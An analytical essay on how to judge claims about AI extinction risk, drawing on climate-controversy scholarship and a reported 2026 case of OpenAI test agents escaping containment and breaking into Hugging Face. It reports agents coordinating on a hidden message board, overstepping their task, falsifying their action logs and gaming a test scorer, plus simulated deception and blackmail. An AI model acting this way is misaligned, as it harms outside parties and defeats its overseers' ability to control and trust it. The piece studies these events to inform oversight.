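In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Hanania concluded from the spread of answers that the field "can't agree on anything". Lever-Tracy's advice to accept what accredited experts say is therefore little help here. But three-quarters of the researchers gave a probability of at least 1%, which is high for an outcome this bad. One of Hanania's readers replied that policy should be very similar whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%. That seems right for cheap precautions such as testing, though a worldwide halt to AI development would be much easier to justify at 17%.

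Newer surveys asked about different events. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of prediction) in May and June 2026. One question was how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. The median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050 to a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median member of the public gave this a 35% chance.

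For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They thought 18 of the risks had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody changed course, and that five would still have one with practical countermeasures. But a financial loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic, so we can infer little about extinction from these figures. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity overall, which are views the same person could hold.

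In 2023 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI unit, said the world needed a body similar to the IPCC for AI. The nearest equivalent is the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. According to its 2026 edition, experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI systems. Nobody can yet make an announcement about AI catastrophe comparable to the IPCC's in 1995 that scientists had detected a human influence on the climate.

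### Measurements and extrapolation

Someone who doubts the hockey stick graph can check the tree-ring data behind it. No comparable record exists for human extinction caused by AI, because that would require systems more capable than any that exist today. The evidence for that risk consists of what present systems do and arguments about what later ones would do.

TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) summarises some of the first kind. During tests, advanced models have violated their instructions and sometimes broken out of containment and hacked into real companies, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026. In controlled simulations, models have reportedly tried to deceive evaluators or blackmail fictional supervisors who were about to shut them down. These cases are good evidence that AI systems can act against their developers' wishes.

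They are much weaker evidence that a system could kill everyone. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Scripps News that a far more intelligent system might trick somebody into making and releasing a deadly virus (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, answered that making one requires the right temperature, sequence and order of assembly, and that a single mistake ruins the result. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, concluded in 2025 that existing safeguards in command systems prevented AI from causing nuclear weapons to be used, according to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). They added that this could change if governments gave AI a part in the decision.

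Xing's objection is strong against present systems. It would be weaker against a system that was better than people at laboratory work, and people disagree about whether anyone will build one. Truong and colleagues found that podcast guests on opposite sides rarely differed over current facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can permanently control a superintelligent system, agree about the present state of the technology but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Climate denialists, by contrast, were prepared to dispute current facts, such as the temperature of Minneapolis.

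### An industry that warns and sells

Few coal executives warned the public about coal, but people inside AI companies have publicly warned about AI. Hsiao (2026) reported in *AI researchers urge international safeguards* that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow the most advanced AI. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were racing to build systems they could not control. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade.

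People disagree about whether AI companies play up the danger or play it down. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told CityNews that doomsday arguments were "sci-fi" and appealed to the companies because they helped with recruitment. Coxon thinks the companies play the danger down, and said that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Both could be right, since a company may want to sound powerful to recruits and safe to regulators.

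If a coal company had admitted in 1991 that coal was warming the climate, the admission would have been strong evidence, because it would have hurt the company. An AI company's warning is harder to interpret because it also advertises how powerful the product is. Coxon's resignation is better evidence that he means what he says, but it is only weak evidence that he is right, because sincere people also make bad forecasts.

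### The cost of waiting

Carbon dioxide accumulates, so every year of delay makes the warming worse, and some losses are permanent. But a government that did nothing in the 1990s could still act in the 2010s, with better evidence and cheaper solar panels. Bengio has said that people had decades to respond to climate change but may not have that long with AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If a catastrophe means losing a tenth of the world's 8.3 billion people, a 1% chance is equivalent, on average, to 8.3 million deaths, and a 0.08% chance to about 660,000. Multiplying a median guess like this is crude, but it shows why someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely may still not want to wait to act.

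Some of the institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before a catastrophe on this scale. If they are right, waiting is less risky, and governments can learn from the first accidents as they did with aircraft. Swoboda and colleagues point out, however, that humanity would probably have only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligent system.

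Acting early can also do harm, because strict rules might delay useful medicines or leave a few companies in control of AI. LeCun told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will mediate the information people receive. Legislators can repeal a bad law, but they may find it difficult once the companies it favoured have become powerful. Even so, the harm is usually easier to undo than extinction. This is a reason to act on a smaller probability of extinction than usual, but someone still has to argue that the probability is more than negligible.

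### What would manufactured doubt look like in an open argument?

When Latour called the climate controversy "artificially maintained", he assumed that it would have ended if nobody had paid to continue it. That was reasonable in 2004, when most climate scientists had stopped arguing about whether human activity was warming the planet. But if every AI company stopped lobbying, the researchers who answered 1% and those who answered 25% would still disagree. Someone who tells the public that the risk of extinction is uncertain is therefore describing the field accurately, unlike the politicians who took Luntz's advice.

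However, some parts of a dispute are settled before others. Anyone who now said that AI systems break out of test environments only in films would be denying something investigators have established. Even where the uncertainty is real, people can exaggerate it or the danger. They may demand more proof from their opponents than from themselves, hide who pays them, or refuse to say what evidence would change their minds. Such behavior doesn't prove bad faith, because careless people do it too, but readers can check for it.

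#### Selective standards of proof

The trade associations that opposed SB 1047 called AI catastrophes theoretical but the bill's damage to innovation real, although the bill had not yet become law. Both harms were forecasts, but only for AI catastrophes did the associations demand proof that people had already been hurt.

People who warn about AI also stretch their evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, claims "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. It bases this partly on a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. A researcher who answered 5% might well call that a significant threat, but the survey figure does not show that most of the 62% who answered below 10% would.

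Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that researchers' median view was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The question researchers answered also covered a permanent loss of human power, which everyone might survive. The Los Angeles Times attributed Hubinger's personal estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changed his timeframe from ten years to "this decade". These small changes make the danger sound greater or the agreement wider. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, was more careful, calling 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but adding that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

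A double standard is harder to notice when it concerns safety tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives a 10% probability to the claim that a system would turn on its users if it could. A test gives an alarming result 60% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. By Bayes' rule, an alarming result raises the probability to 25% and a reassuring one lowers it to about 5%. In general, if T is the claim and A is an alarming result,

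P(T) = P(A) × P(T given A) + P(not-A) × P(T given not-A)

In the example this is 0.24 × 0.25 + 0.76 × 0.053, which is again 0.10. An alarming result can raise the estimate only if a reassuring one would have lowered it. A model may behave well because it recognises the test, so good behaviour may lower the estimate only slightly. But someone who says good behaviour never counts as evidence cannot treat bad behaviour as evidence. The rule also applies to a sceptic who dismisses every alarming simulation as contrived and then cites a model's good behaviour in other simulations.

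#### Hidden funding

Payment misleads readers most when they do not know about it, but many of the interests in the AI dispute are disclosed. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies, one of whom put the chance of extinction at about half. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admitted the sample was unrepresentative and said it broadly agreed with Coxon. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. On the other side, Hanania's sceptical article about experts carries a notice that the AI company Mechanize sponsored it.

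Readers can allow for interests like these, but there may be others they don't know about. Outsiders saw the tobacco companies' internal memos, for example, only decades after executives wrote them.

#### What evidence would be enough?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they resemble religious arguments. This criticism clearly applies to Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who thinks human extinction is the most likely outcome. If he is right, nobody can safely test his prediction by building the system. But he and Eliezer Yudkowsky also claim that the goals developers train into a system will stop mattering once it can rewrite itself. Researchers could test versions of that claim on weaker systems, and Soares could say beforehand which results would make him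 less worried.

Hubinger's estimate has a different weakness: a single forecast like this is almost impossible to refute. If everyone is alive in ten years, he can correctly say that something with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. Readers therefore have to judge the estimate by the reasons behind it and by how well his other forecasts turn out.

Sceptics should answer the same question. Broad and Metz report in *AI could possibly end humanity* that Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the world is "very far away" from an AI that escapes and kills millions. He could say what would show that it was getting closer, perhaps the smaller disaster the Forecasting Research Institute asked about. A sceptic who names such a sign in advance cannot easily demand stronger evidence after it appears. Since engineers will ground an aircraft for a cracked part, he should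 also explain why the evidence has to include fifty deaths.

### Buttel and the distraction argument

The distraction argument resembles Buttel and Taylor's complaint that talk of global warming hid conflicts between rich and poor. When a danger threatens everyone, asking who is losing out now can seem to miss the point. Buttel and Taylor also objected to climate modellers and environmental groups setting the agenda, and many critics of AI risk object to technology executives doing so.

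The British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues defend this focus by comparing the event to climate summits, where delegates naturally put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution. Buttel and Taylor would not have accepted this defence, because they thought putting the global problem first was the mistake. The comparison shows that such a focus is normal at an international meeting, but it could still leave out something important.

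Buttel doubted a finding that he admitted most scientists accepted, and he took his doubts partly from a think tank. A critic who doubts that AI will cause extinction has many AI researchers on her side, so she doesn't need to rely on a think tank. She may be wrong, but disagreeing with Bengio or Hinton doesn't in itself repeat Buttel's mistake.

She would repeat it if she treated the political complaint as a reason for the doubt. Buttel acknowledged in a partial retraction in 1993 that dissecting people's beliefs about a problem does not change the problem itself. Likewise, whether advanced AI systems would escape human control does not depend on who funds the warnings or whether the people giving them are sincere.

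Buttel's political complaint never depended on doubting global warming, so the retraction does not show that the complaint was wrong. It is also unclear whether new evidence persuaded Buttel, since Hansson found little documentation of why constructivists stopped attacking climate science. Nor is the retraction a reason to expect that people who doubt AI catastrophe will have to retract too, because global warming was already under way when Buttel doubted it, whereas AI catastrophe remains a forecast.

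## What would it mean to treat AI risk as a matter of concern?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment designed to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a computer.) Latour wanted critics to describe a thing together with whatever supports it and whomever it affects. The break-in is a good case for trying this because several groups have investigated it and disagree. Sociologists such as Noortje Marres have mapped public controversies about AI, but Latour's essay doesn't discuss an event like this, so applying it here is an extrapolation, as are any rules for critics that result.

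### Who investigated, and what could they see?

OpenAI investigated itself, with advice from outside firms. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI said it had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest came from the public model GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, and connected the two events the next day.

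OpenAI also listed earlier warnings. In May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on a shared service and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to agents in an ExploitGym test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service. They took the service offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

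Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

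OpenAI set the dates the three could examine. They agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. They could not run the research model. The scope excluded how its behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and how well OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The three took no payment, but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

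Hugging Face reconstructed the events itself from about 17,600 recorded actions. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry on 9 September, and fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public and misled people about its safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered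 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### The break-in as proof of danger

Strong facts support the view that the break-in is plain proof of danger. OpenAI had not told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then joined in. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though these were only small tests.

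Concluding from these facts that AI has begun to escape human control and may end up killing everyone leaves out why the agents behaved as they did. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the way the task requires, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually stuck on one of these. They went to great lengths to fool a check on their methods that OpenAI had never installed. The attack was real, but it is a poor guide to how often the same models would misbehave on tasks they could finish, with the usual safeguards on. As Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) points out, measuring such failures helps people build protections but does not give a rate for future catastrophes.

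### The break-in as hype

A critic who suspects hype can reply that most of the people telling this story gain from it. OpenAI lets investors know that it has a formidable unreleased model. METR wants companies to allow more outside investigations, the kind of work it does. Hawley is promoting a liability bill. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and he defends them as part of the answer to AI's risks.

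These are real interests, but they do not affect whether the agents were inside Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI cannot have made it up as an advertisement. The publicity has also been costly, since California is suing OpenAI and wants it to give up any profits from the practices at issue. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. That would be strange for a company trying to frighten people, although it might still prefer to publicise impressive failures and keep quiet about embarrassing ones.

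Bonta also objected to how people told the story, which he said had "evoked science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He attributed the attack to a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. Like many constructivist critics, he shifted attention from the machines to the institution behind them, but he did so to get a court to restrain the company. His explanation is compatible with the one he mocked, because the agents broke in without instructions to do so and people at OpenAI had earlier decided not to stop a test that was going wrong.

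### The break-in as a matter of concern

A description of the break-in as a matter of concern would include the agents, the people, and how anyone knows what they did. The transcripts are the main evidence, and most of them are missing a little of the agents' activity. They were also far too long for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They did not notice it lying, but they doubted they would have noticed if it had.

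Thomas Wolf, one of Hugging Face's founders, told an audience in Helsinki that safety restrictions on closed models had stopped the company from using them to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents, so it had to use an open one, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. OpenAI had lifted the same kind of restriction for METR, which it had invited to investigate. This made METR's work easier than Hugging Face's.

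The description should also include the institutions involved. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. The affected parties include Hugging Face and people whose exposed passwords or access keys the agents used. California's complaint also mentions incidents involving the RubyGems code repository, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites.

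Some of this is a reason to trust METR's findings less. But it also shows readers which findings to doubt, unlike the remark that METR benefits from such incidents. The number of messages is fairly reliable, for example, but an anecdote that GPT-5.6 Sol picked out and summarised is less so.

### What this adds for a regulator

The longer description gives a regulator particular things to change, such as who can stop a test. On 27 June the monitoring system worked, but the people responding to it let the test continue. California alleges that, similarly, OpenAI detected another escape within minutes on 20 September but that the training run continued for two hours before human reviewers intervened. If so, a rule requiring better detection would have achieved little by itself. A regulator could instead require some alerts to halt a run automatically until a senior person has looked at it.

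Since the agents tried to falsify their records, companies should also keep a copy where agents cannot reach it. A regulator could require companies to warn outsiders as soon as they suspect an agent has entered someone else's system, and to help the victims analyse what happened.

The most important gap concerns training. OpenAI said it trained the research model while agents had access to an unintended message board and the internet, so the model may have learned to look for such access. If so, fixing the test environment would not remove the behavior, and other models trained at the same time might share it. Wijk and colleagues were not allowed to investigate this, and the context OpenAI redacted was about training and use.

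According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has proposed that companies log incidents systematically and that independent researchers conduct or review investigations into the worst ones, including how the behaviour arose in training. METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, which partly supports OpenAI's complaint about being singled out and is a reason to apply any such rule to the whole industry.

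A good accident investigator would look into most of these things without having read Latour, as the *Columbia* investigators did. His essay is more useful to critics, who may have learned to stop investigating a claim once they find that it serves someone's interests.

### Rules for a critic

A critic should say which things are constructed, and can do so without denying the break-in at Hugging Face. Here, people constructed the test, including its impossible tasks. OpenAI chose the dates that outsiders could examine. Journalists and senators chose the word "rogue", and an agent's "motive" is an interpretation of text that a model produced. The figure of 80 incidents depends on what OpenAI counted as losing control, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* warns that it does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

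She should also say whether her point is about the danger itself or only about how people frame it. Bonta's remark about science fiction is about framing, because the attack did the same damage whatever films it reminds people of. The impossible tasks are relevant to the danger, because they affect how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. Bonta's claim about company culture is too, since a company that ignores warnings is more likely to have another incident. If she isn't sure which kind of point she is making, she can ask whether her estimate of the danger would change if the point were false.

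Claims of safety need the same scrutiny. OpenAI stated that the incident had no impact on its customers' data and that the safeguards it uses in its products would have detected the attack. Wijk and colleagues thought one set of safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but checking this was outside their scope. OpenAI called the test environment "secure" in a section heading, a few pages before it explained how agents had got out. In November Delangue put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at close to zero, while his company was preparing for its $12.93 billion sale to Nvidia, which makes AI chips. Critics who mention salaries in response to an Anthropic researcher's estimate of 10% should also mention the sale in response to Delangue's estimate, and should ask both for their reasons.

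Finally, she should state which rules would still be justified if she is right. Hawley did this at a hearing on 30 September. He did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, but he wanted companies to pay for damage caused by agents they had designed recklessly. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports his irritation with executives' "talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us". He also opposed letting the companies help write the rules or exempting them from competition law. So he suspected the industry of using the danger for its own purposes, and concluded that it needed more regulation.

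Liability, incident reports and outside investigations would be reasonable even if the chance of extinction were zero, because companies can be hacked either way. Bernie Sanders's bill would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). The case for that ban depends much more on how likely a catastrophe is. A critic who considers extinction far-fetched could oppose the ban and support the other measures in the same paragraph. A lobbyist could still quote half of it, as the business groups did with Lofgren's letter, but anyone who looked up the rest would see that the critic supports measures the lobbyist opposes. Under this rule, the critic only has to add something, so she doesn't have to hide an inconvenient finding.

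### Can a fuller description rank competing claims?

A description that includes everybody's account might give readers more accounts but no way to choose between them. The dispute over the agents' motive is a fair case for judging this objection. In late July Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and Hugging Face's investigators thought so too. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. Many of the agents already had a way to produce the right answer, but their reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to disqualify them for how they had got it.

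Hugging Face had records of what the agents did on its servers. METR's team also had the agents' messages and reasoning, which are better evidence of why the agents did it, even allowing for an unreliable AI reader. METR's account is therefore more likely. Describing what each group could see helps, but somebody still has to make an ordinary judgement about the evidence after the description is finished.

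The same method supports only part of Hawley's claim that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. He cited METR's assessment as evidence, but MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* points out that the assessment did not determine when OpenAI knew. OpenAI's own report is better evidence for him, because its staff had connected the agents with the message board by 27 June. But it also claims that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp what the board meant. Hawley was right about some of the staff, but it is still unproven that the executives knew.

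The description gives no ranking on extinction. Delangue and Evan Hubinger could agree on every fact about July and still estimate the risk of extinction at nearly zero and more than 10%, respectively, because those estimates depend on how more capable models will behave.

### Who can afford to take part?

Keller objected that people do not come to Latour's assemblies with equal means, and the investigation of the break-in bears him out. OpenAI owned the evidence, chose the investigators, set the dates and supplied the computing power. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to OpenAI that "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access were no substitute for public release. He and other House members had asked for incident logs by 24 August and received only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI*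 (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

Casar's criticism of the arrangement is fair, but it is a little hard on the investigators. They asked for more data after finding gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they published a long account of what they could not see. OpenAI also let them publish findings that embarrassed it. But all of this depended on OpenAI's consent. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted a neutral investigator with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and a law requiring one if companies refused.

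Inviting more people to the meeting would not have solved this, because none of them could have made OpenAI hand anything over. California's attorney general had that power, and his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. The figure of more than 80 incidents comes from what OpenAI told his office. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reported that Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, made a similar point at the Senate hearing about the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge, which companies could stop feeling bound by.

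An attorney general is not neutral either, since he is trying to win a case. His lawsuit may bring out more documents, but his lawyers will pick the ones that help them. A permanent investigating body would have less reason to be selective, provided that the companies did not choose its members or control its budget. It could still bill the company whose agents caused an incident for the investigation. Hugging Face had the staff to reconstruct the attack itself, but a small charity or a school whose records an agent had opened probably could not, and might have to rely on the company responsible for an explanation.
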